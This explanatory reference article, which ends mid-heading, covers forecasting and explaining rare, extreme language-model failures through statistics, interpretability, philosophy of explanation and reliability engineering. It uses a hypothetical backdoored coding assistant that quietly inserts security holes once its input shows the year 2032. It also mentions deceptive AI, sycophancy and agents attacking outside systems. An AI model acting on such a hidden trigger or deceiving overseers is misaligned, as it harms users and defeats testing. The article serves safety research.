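# Understanding Rare, Extreme AI Failures Before They Happen

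## Rare failures, and three things one can know about them beforehand

A rare extreme failure of an AI system is a severe unwanted behaviour so unlikely in any single use that ordinary testing does not show it. Examples would be a chatbot that urges self-harm once in several million conversations, or a coding agent that very occasionally deletes the files it should repair. Concern about such failures has grown with large language models, which power most current chatbots and agents, because developers test these models on small samples and then release them to very many people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, lists ChatGPT encouraging self-mutilation and Google's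 Gemini telling a user to die among the incidents that came to light after release.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer doesn't vary. A rollout is one complete sampled run of a model on one input.

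### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per use. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 independent tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. At 100 million uses a day, it occurs about 100 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate deployment risk from test results, multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure per query. The result is an average, so an expected count of one does not mean a failure is certain. At one million uses a day the expected count is one, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%.

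A clean test record limits how high the failure probability p is likely to be, but does not show that it is zero. If N independent tests show no failure, the usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, which raises the upper bound to about 3.7/N. The formula in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives this higher bound at 95% confidence.

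| Probability per use | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Expected failures a day at 100 million uses | Clean tests needed for a 95% bound at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1 | 300 million |

After ten thousand tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.0003, which at 100 million uses a day would mean up to 30,000 failures daily. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects.

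The rule also rests on assumptions that tests of language models often violate. The tests must be independent and resemble real use, so a hundred prompts repeated a hundred times each do not count as 10,000 independent samples of what users will ask. Testers must also notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check, when a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In tests of language models, a second language model commonly judges whether a failure occurred. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) concede in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently misaligned system could do harm that the judges miss.

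### Rare inputs and rare samples

A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare, or because an ordinary input triggers it in only a small fraction of sampled outputs. The elicitation probability distinguishes these cases. Jones and colleagues define it as the chance that one sampled output to a fixed query shows the behaviour in question. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the queries that users send. A model that always fails on one query in a million and never on the others therefore has the same overall rate as a model that fails on every query with probability one in a million.

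Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate the rare-input case by running small models at temperature zero, so the input determines the output. They estimate how often a randomly drawn input will make the model produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the more worrying example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Triggers can also be quite ordinary. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for natural-language categories of user queries that make a model violate the written specification of its character and are general enough to turn up in real use.

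Angell and colleagues provide the clearest numbers for the rare-sample case. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without the trick phrasing known as a jailbreak, and gave them to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise reports failures in every configuration it sampled, with the prompt and settings held constant.

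Plain sampling from real traffic would find both kinds of failure equally slowly, but each needs a different shortcut. Repeating a fixed set of prompts many times can produce rare samples, but it will never reach a date trigger that none of the prompts contains. Varying the prompts widely can reach the trigger, but with one answer per prompt it is no faster than plain sampling at finding a failure that any prompt might produce. Testers who have a triggering input can also usually repeat the failure at will, whereas a one-in-a-million sample may take another million rollouts to see again.

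In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the original wording harmfully with probability 0.00000013. For the worst paraphrase the estimate was 0.28, about two million times higher. A failure that seems to be a rare accident of sampling under one wording can be common under a similar one, so a single query's elicitation probability is a poor guide to the probabilities for similar queries.

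The distinction also determines which measure a developer should use. Jones and colleagues use "behavior frequency" for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and "aggregate risk" for the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, the behavior frequency is zero at any ordinary threshold, but the aggregate risk is above 99.99%.

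How rare an input is also depends on the population of inputs, which can change. Wu and Hilton give such changes as their main reason for caring about events too rare to arise in training. Users may adopt a new phrasing, or an attacker may search for the bad input on purpose. In the 2032 example, the trigger would go from almost never being present to almost always being present when that year began.

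### Severity is a separate question

The arithmetic does not measure how bad a failure is. Gibberish may be as rare as instructions for making a weapon, and severe errors may be common. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) scored dangerous errors separately from wrong answers for 34 models on a set of clinical questions. The dangerous errors clustered on a few questions that many models failed in the same way. All 34 models answered the worst question incorrectly, and 33 made an error that the researchers classed as high-risk. A severe failure is nearly certain on an input like that, and one test would expose it if somebody thought to include the question.

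A stated failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* therefore reports its projections under three nested definitions: harmful output only, harmful output plus any failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. Some behaviours would be too catastrophic to occur even once in deployment. Wu and Hilton point out that training alone cannot make the probability of such behaviours low enough, because deployment may involve many more inputs than training did.

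### Rate, instance and mechanism

Understanding a failure can mean knowing its rate (how often it occurs), having an instance (a concrete example of it), or knowing its mechanism (the internal cause that explains the failure and predicts new cases). A variation on Hilton's example shows that each is possible without the others. In it, a coding assistant writes sound code until something in its input indicates that the year is 2032 or later, and then it inserts security holes.

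Suppose that a user posts a transcript in which the assistant has inserted such a hole. The developer now has an instance, but can't tell from the transcript how often this happens or that the date triggered it, since the date may be one line among several hundred. Suppose instead that every test has passed, but the developer extrapolates from the probabilities the model gave to bad outputs in those tests and concludes that one job in a million will end with a security hole. The developer then has a rate, but no instance or mechanism. Or suppose that an engineer examines the network and finds a component that compares dates and, past a certain year, switches on another component that writes vulnerable code. She has the mechanism, but she hasn't yet run an input that sets it off, and she can't work out the rate from the network because it depends on how many users' files contain such dates.

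Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which two of the three, the mechanism and the probability, are easy to know, but the third, a specific instance, is out of reach. SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. If a model computed it, we would fully know the model's mechanism, and the probability of any particular output would be about one in 2^256. But finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible. A method that has to find instances before it can estimate their rate would therefore fail, whereas reasoning about the formula would give the rate immediately. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* builds on this possibility by proposing to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without running the network on concrete inputs.

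A tester who optimises prompts to produce a behaviour may find instances that, as Jones and colleagues put it, are "too rare to ever come up in practice". The tester may also vary the wrong part of the input and miss a behaviour that users will encounter. An instance proves that a failure is possible, which is sometimes enough to make a decision, but it is poor evidence of how much a developer should worry.

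### In advance of what?

Whether anyone can explain a failure "in advance" depends on whether that means before discovery, before deployment, or before recurrence. Before discovery, nobody has seen the failure. Before deployment, testers may have seen it, but users have not. Before recurrence, the damage is done and the aim is to prevent a repetition. Those who investigated the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems were in this last position.

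Much disagreement comes from using "before" in different senses. Suppose that testers provoke the coding assistant into inserting a security hole. A week later, and a month before release, their colleagues trace the fault to the date. The researchers needed the laboratory failure to find the explanation, but they found it before customers could encounter the fault. The case therefore supports both the claim that explanation always follows failure and the claim that researchers can explain failures before release.

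The hardest standard is knowing about a failure before anyone has discovered it. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues meet this standard for rates, because they cover behaviours absent from the evaluation answers. But the researchers chose those behaviours beforehand, such as giving instructions for a named chemical, and could then measure how close the model came to each. They could not have done this for a failure nobody had imagined, because they would have had no specific behaviour to measure.

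### What a proportionate tool would cost

Even a tool that works may take more resources than the problem warrants, or give more detail than anyone needs. This reference uses its own term, "proportionate tool", for a tool whose resource use and level of detail match the rarity and severity of the failure. A rough estimate of the failure rate may be enough for an answer that is embarrassing but harmless. If a behaviour must not happen even once, a developer can justify using a lot of resources and will probably want to understand the mechanism too, because a low estimated rate isn't very reassuring if the inputs later change.

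Naive sampling, which runs the model and counts failures, is the baseline to beat. It takes 1/p rollouts on average to see one failure of probability p, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the rate takes more. With N rollouts, the typical error as a fraction of p is the square root of (1 − p)/(pN), so an estimate good to within 10% needs roughly 100/p rollouts, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) states that, for a given relative error, the number of runs must grow roughly in proportion to 1/p.

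The number of samples a useful tool needs must therefore grow more slowly than 1/p as failures become rarer. Engineers who simulate safety-critical systems have formalized this requirement. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) requires the number of samples to grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, apart from minor factors, a property specialists call "logarithmically efficient". When p falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, naive sampling needs 10,000 times as many samples, while a logarithmically efficient estimator needs about twice as many.

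Recent work on language models mostly reports its reduction in sampling as a multiple. Angell and colleagues match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a 30-fold reduction. A fixed multiple would not solve the problem, because even with 30 times fewer rollouts, seeing a single one-in-a-billion failure would still take about 33 million. There is some evidence that the multiple grows as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues found a wider gap between their method and brute-force sampling when unwanted answers were rarer, but they could check this only at rates high enough for brute-force sampling to provide a comparison.

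### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A language model is a stack of layers, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

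Logits give a tester more information than sampled text does. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tester can calculate that a particular harmful sentence has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing without running a trillion rollouts. Jones and colleagues rely on this in most of their experiments. But the same harmful content can be worded in countless ways, and this calculation covers only one of them.

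Researchers often train probes to learn what activations represent. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether the model is answering a harmful request. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which testers don't have for a failure nobody has seen.

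Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these components features and guess what each one means from the texts on which it is active. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or styles. But the guesses can be wrong, and a concept that hardly ever occurs in the training text may get no feature, which limits the method's use for rare failures.

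Probes and features give correlations, so a claim about mechanism needs a causal test. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs, by deleting a feature, strengthening it or copying in values from another run, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Activation steering is a simple example. Angell and colleagues subtract the average activations on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones to get a direction, then add a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model generates text. This makes harmful answers more frequent, which shows that the direction can push the model towards harm, but not that the model's rare failures arise in the same way without steering.

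For some purposes the weaker result is enough. Nazeri and colleagues also steer the model towards harmful answers, but only to search for them. They then add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful answers they find, and this sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm. If the steering direction is poor, they find less, and the lower bound is less informative but still valid.

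Researchers disagree about how much a person must understand for a mechanism to count as known. Most interpretability research aims for a partial explanation that a human can follow. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* instead proposes explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, at least as well as random sampling would. These explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

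## Arguments about whether explanation has to come after the event

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether explaining an event and predicting it are the same reasoning done at different times. If they are, someone could in principle have used a complete explanation of a rare failure to predict it. Psychologists, accident researchers and reliability engineers have given reasons to doubt that this helps much with predicting failures in practice.

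### Explanation as late prediction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and facts about the circumstances, and whose conclusion states what happened. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column first dips and then climbs. Both movements follow from facts about the tube and the water, together with the laws that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. In a sound explanation, the conclusion must follow logically, the derivation must depend on the laws, and the premises must be testable and true.

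Anyone who had those premises before using the thermometer could have used the same argument to predict what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction differ only in whether we learn of the event before or after we assemble the premises. They write that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

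Many everyday explanations fail this test. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a car that turned over "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, since the explanation contains no laws and leaves out most of the circumstances. They allow that such an incomplete explanation can still suggest directions for further research.

The thesis is about logic, so it doesn't imply that anyone could have found the premises in time. An investigation that identifies the cause a year after the damage can fully meet the standard if knowing the cause beforehand would have allowed someone to predict the damage.

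### The case of paresis

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the symmetry thesis in 1959 with a medical example. Only untreated syphilis causes paresis, a brain disease, but few syphilis patients develop it. A doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict that paresis will not follow. If it does, the doctor can still explain it by the syphilis. Scriven concluded that an explanation can be sound even if it could not have served as a prediction.

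Hempel replied that the explanation is incomplete because paresis so rarely follows syphilis. Syphilis is a necessary condition for paresis, and a necessary condition does not usually explain an event. Otherwise we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. Hempel held that an acceptable explanation of an event must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability.

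He was less confident about the converse claim, that every good prediction is also a possible explanation. Experiments may strongly support the claim that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature, but not show why it does. Similarly, a forecast of a model's failure rate can be accurate without explaining the mechanism that causes the failures.

The coding assistant that inserts security holes when its input indicates the year 2032 or later fits the symmetry thesis well. An engineer who knows about the date comparison inside the network can predict which inputs will trigger the failure, including untested ones. To predict when the first customer will be affected, she must also know what files customers will send. Hempel acknowledged that even astronomers forecasting the planets' positions must make this kind of assumption, for example that no unexpected comet will hit Mars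 in the meantime.

A failure that depends on random sampling is closer to the paresis case. Suppose a model answers an ordinary request harmfully once in a million samples, and a developer explains one such answer by saying that safety training never removed the harmful knowledge. The remaining knowledge may be a necessary condition, but someone who knew only about it should still predict a safe answer for any single sample. Scriven would accept the explanation, whereas Hempel would ask what distinguished this sample from the other 999,999.

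A language model selects tokens using random numbers from a generator, and anyone who knows the generator's starting value, the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can usually reproduce the output exactly. The harmful answer then follows from these premises, as Hempel and Oppenheim require of an explanation. But deducing the answer this way only means running the program again, and the developer learns nothing about how the model will respond to the next prompt or starting value. Knowing a mechanism therefore takes more than deducing the one event that occurred.

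Explaining the probability of harm is often more useful than explaining an individual sample. A developer can ask why one prompt leads to harm once in a million samples when a similar prompt does so once in four. That difference is stable, and researchers can test explanations of it, even if no explanation could single out the harmful sample.

Scriven's example also bears on prevention, which the dispute about logic leaves out. Doctors who treat syphilis early prevent paresis without knowing which patients would have developed it. A developer who can eliminate a necessary condition for a failure, perhaps by removing certain documents from the training data, could likewise prevent the failure without being able to predict when it would have occurred.

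### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was foreseeable. Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only this material. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that a particular one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of these groups. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

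English-speaking students who read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events, and reporting an outcome raised its perceived probability in all of them, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the multiplier tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. If the same holds for engineers, they will exaggerate the foreseeability of rare failures most.

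The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The description included the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one class of students rated this fact 5.78 on average if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, an engineer who reads a transcript knowing that it ends in a security hole may see the line containing the date as an obvious warning, although before the failure it was one of several hundred unremarkable lines.

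Telling students to disregard the outcome made little difference. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely than students who really didn't know. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of uninformed students elsewhere, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants in 2021 and found the bias again. But Seda and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance, reported in 2025 that the original experiment replicates poorly. So the 1975 figures are a weak guide to how strong the bias would be in a team investigating an AI failure.

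Some revision after the fact is also reasonable. Fischhoff points out that a person who has seen four wars just like the one with the Gurkhas still learns something about wars of that kind from the result of a fifth. The mistake is to believe that one knew it before. He and Ruth Beyth observed this mistake by asking people for predictions just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the participants later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred.

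Beyth and Fischhoff could show the error because they had recorded the original estimates. Investigators of an AI failure can take the same precaution by writing down what their explanation predicts for untested inputs before running them. An explanation that fits the known transcript but predicts the new results no better than chance does not generalize beyond that transcript.

### Accidents from unforeseen interactions

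Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued that foresight would fail in some systems even if people judged the evidence perfectly. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. It depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Book Review*, a summary on an Ohio University site, defines a system as interactively complex if two or more separate failures can interact in unexpected ways, sometimes disabling the backups meant to contain them. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a notice of the book for people who work on patient safety, defines a process as tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once it has started.

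In a system with both properties, designers can't list every interaction beforehand because small faults can combine in too many ways. Operators can't work them out during the emergency because the process can't be paused, and for a critical period they may not understand what they are seeing. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of the system made them inevitable, however rare they were. He recommended that society abandon some of the most dangerous technologies, scale them back or redesign them with simpler and looser connections.

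Other social scientists disputed that these accidents are inevitable. They studied what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and argued that constant training, spare capacity and attention to small errors can keep accidents very rare in systems that Perrow would class as complex and tightly coupled. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since accidents can be very rare and still be inevitable in the long run. They do disagree about whether better foresight is worth investing in.

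The record since Perrow's book came out in 1984 does not settle whether explanation has to come after the event. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the revised edition, notes that the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters all came after the book, and says they bore out its warnings. Perrow did predict the kind of system in which disasters would happen, but he didn't specify the failures. A list of disasters also can't show how many equally complex systems ran for decades without one.

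A language model that answers a single question fits Perrow's account poorly because, although its computation is complex, usually nobody has to act on the answer within seconds. An agent that runs commands on live systems fits better, because it may take its next step before anyone has read the last one. Developers can loosen this coupling by making the agent wait for approval before irreversible steps, which protects against interactions they haven't thought of. Perrow's argument is also compatible with explaining accidents afterwards. The operators at Three Mile Island did not understand their situation at the time, but investigators later reconstructed how the separate failures had combined.

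### How much testing would be enough

Reliability engineers became similarly pessimistic through calculation. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, defend such targets as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this one would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They then ask what it would take to show that software is that reliable.

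They assume that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is e^(−λt). An engineer's beliefs about λ before testing take the form of a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, a and b. If the software then runs for t₀ hours without a failure, averaging e^(−λt) over the updated beliefs gives:

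P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Littlewood and Strigini set a to 1 and b to 0 to represent an engineer who starts out knowing nothing, which reduces this to t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify no more than even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. For even odds on a billion hours, the engineer would first need a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

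The same formula works approximately for queries instead of hours. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer who began with no other information should give a model about a 0.01% chance of getting through 100 million uses without a failure. The rule of three uses the same test record to put a ceiling on the failure rate, but this calculation shows how little a developer can infer from that record about the first day of heavy use.

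Developers have other information, and the formula allows for it through a and b. But when the test is much shorter than the period the claim covers, the conclusion depends mostly on this prior information. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. She can reach that conclusion only if she more or less believed it before the test began.

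Finding and fixing faults helps less and less over time, since the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the accumulated test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

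Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. To see one failure, testers would expect to run a single copy for 1,141,550 years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

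They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. With the same reliability target and a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input an hour would need 31.7 years of testing, but one that receives one input a month would need only 16 days.

Something like this exception applies to language models, because developers can run many copies at once instead of waiting for users. If 10,000 copies each completed one answer a second, they would produce a one-in-a-billion failure after about 28 hours on average. But a model that receives billions of queries a day would produce the same failure for a user within a day. To find such failures before users do by plain testing, a developer would have to use roughly as much computing for the tests as for the service itself.

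Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and reported that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now about the test equipment, especially the oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject a common reading of their work that sets a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

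This doubt also applies to the language models that judge other models' answers. More runs won't help if the judge doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up the difference. A company might point to its past successes, but if a development method has produced n satisfactory products in n attempts and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will be satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give about 92%, far below the confidence needed when a failure could be catastrophic. Mathematical proofs of a program's properties can be stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet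 the strictest targets.

### Searching for a failure nobody has described

Every calculation so far, like the training of a probe, requires someone to have defined the failure first. It seems to follow that nobody can search for a failure that nobody has yet described, so the first example must come by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts a version of this argument for ordinary testing. Its *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that benchmarks, because people write them, can cover only risks that people have already thought of.

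One reply is that a description can be broad. Testers who had never imagined a chatbot urging a user to cut himself could still have asked a judge to flag any answer that might injure the user. Rahn and colleagues' search for violations of a model's written character specification takes this approach, since the specification covers many behaviours that its writers didn't list one by one. Broad descriptions leave fewer failures that testers can't describe in advance. But the broader the instruction, the more harmless answers the judge will flag, and it may still miss harm that looks like good work, such as a subtle security hole in code that seems competent to anyone who doesn't know that type of hole. A broad description also doesn't make the input that triggers a failure any more common.

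Another reply is that researchers can look for departures from normal processing without first having a description of the failure. Mechanistic anomaly detection does this for single inputs, by checking whether the model produced an output through its usual internal process. Model diffing does it for whole models, by looking for differences between them. Anthropic compares its diffing method to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so that they don't have to reread a million lines to approve an update.

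In one comparison, the method found a feature in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that Anthropic interprets as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, a topic it otherwise refuses to discuss. They found the feature in all five repetitions of the procedure.

Anthropic presents this as the kind of "unknown unknown" that conventional tests can miss. It is a weaker example than that suggests, because the researchers chose to compare these models after reading reports that another Chinese model refused questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. They didn't specify what the method should find, but they knew roughly what would interest them when they read the results. That knowledge matters because a single comparison can produce thousands of features, few of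 which correspond to a real risk, and someone has to choose among them.

Detecting a departure from normal also requires something normal to compare with. If the older model has the same fault as the newer one, comparing them won't reveal it. And most departures are harmless, since updates are meant to change the model.

The last reply is that a known mechanism also applies to cases nobody has seen. One example from physics began with a failure. In the seventeenth century people knew that suction pumps could not lift water more than about 34 feet, but could not explain why. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up the pipe and can balance only a column of that height. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so his explanation implied that air would support a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high, which he confirmed. It also implied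 that the column would be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a barometer up the Puy de Dôme.

Torricelli explained one failure after the event and predicted others before anyone had observed them. Engineers who understand the date comparison in the coding assistant can likewise predict its failures in every later year and every programming language it writes. They could also check whether other models contain a similar comparison. This is the best argument for research on mechanisms, but it depends on already having found one. Torricelli had a failed pump to explain, and the reply doesn't show how to find a first mechanism before any failure has been observed.

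### What a neural network allows

Developers who have kept a model's weights and the full input can repeat a run, then change one line and run it again. Historians can't rerun the war of 1814, and doctors can't give one patient syphilis a thousand times to see how often paresis follows. For example, if the security hole disappears when an engineer changes 2032 to 2024 in the file, and returns when she changes it back, then the date matters, even if many other lines looked suspicious in hindsight.

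Repetition also lets a developer estimate how likely the outcome really was, a question that Fischhoff thought had no clear answer for unique historical events. The developer can run the same prompt 10,000 times on the model as it was before the incident. If the failure appears in 3,000 runs, testers who tried that prompt should have caught it. If it never appears, anyone who now calls it obvious is probably wrong, at least about what that prompt alone would have revealed.

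Studying a failure after it happens has practical limits. Outsiders often have no access to the weights of commercial models. When an agent has exchanged messages with live websites or people, developers can replay the model's side of the exchange but can't make those websites or people respond as they did. If developers change an early step, they have to guess what the reply would have been.

Being able to inspect a system's internals also helps less than it might appear to. Engineers in 1993 could read every line of their programs and rerun them, yet Littlewood and Strigini found no way to validate the strictest reliability targets. A neural network is in some ways harder to understand, because its weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote, with no comments to explain them.

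Networks can show warning signs before they fail, which Littlewood and Strigini found lacking in ordinary software. A structural engineer can overload a beam and see it bend before it breaks, but a conventional program usually works perfectly until an exact combination of events makes it fail. A language model assigns a probability to the bad output even when it produces a good one, and this probability can rise from one in a trillion to one in a million before any tester sees a failure. The warning is imperfect because the probability can also jump, as it did between paraphrases of one request in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

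### What interpretability researchers have promised

In 2023, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, described an ambitious way to avoid having to specify failures. Researchers would aim to make a complete, readable list of a model's features, then check whether any of them corresponds to, say, deceiving the user. Their conclusion would hold for every input, including untried ones. Olah offered this as a hope for the field. Sparse autoencoders can't guarantee that the list would include every rare concept.

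Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more modest goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic aimed to make interpretability able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027, and compared such an examination to a brain scan. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same year. He doubted that interpretability, or any other known method, would give high confidence that an advanced model was not deceptive, partly because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He still recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

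Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable the methods will become, but for rare extreme failures it matters at least as much that Amodei's goal is to find "most" problems, not all of them. A method could find 95% of a model's problems and miss all of the rare ones, particularly if researchers measured its success on problems common enough for them to have examples.

By March 2026 Anthropic was making narrower claims for its diffing tool. It described the tool as a screening method that could become useful to auditors but was no "silver bullet", and said it had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. It also suggested that such a comparison might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the update reached users. That may be true, but Anthropic already knew the outcome when it made the suggestion. A fair test would give the tool to people who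 don't know which of several updates went wrong, or whether any did.

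## Forecasting failure rates from a model's outputs

A model that passes every test may still have come close to failing some of them. The rule of three doesn't account for this because it uses only the number of tests passed. The probabilities behind the model's answers contain more information, and since early 2025 researchers have developed several ways to forecast failures from them. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the even riskier ones that more users would send. Angell and colleagues, and later Pernice and Aranguri, instead estimate how often one particular prompt leads to harm, using a less safe version of the model.

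### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

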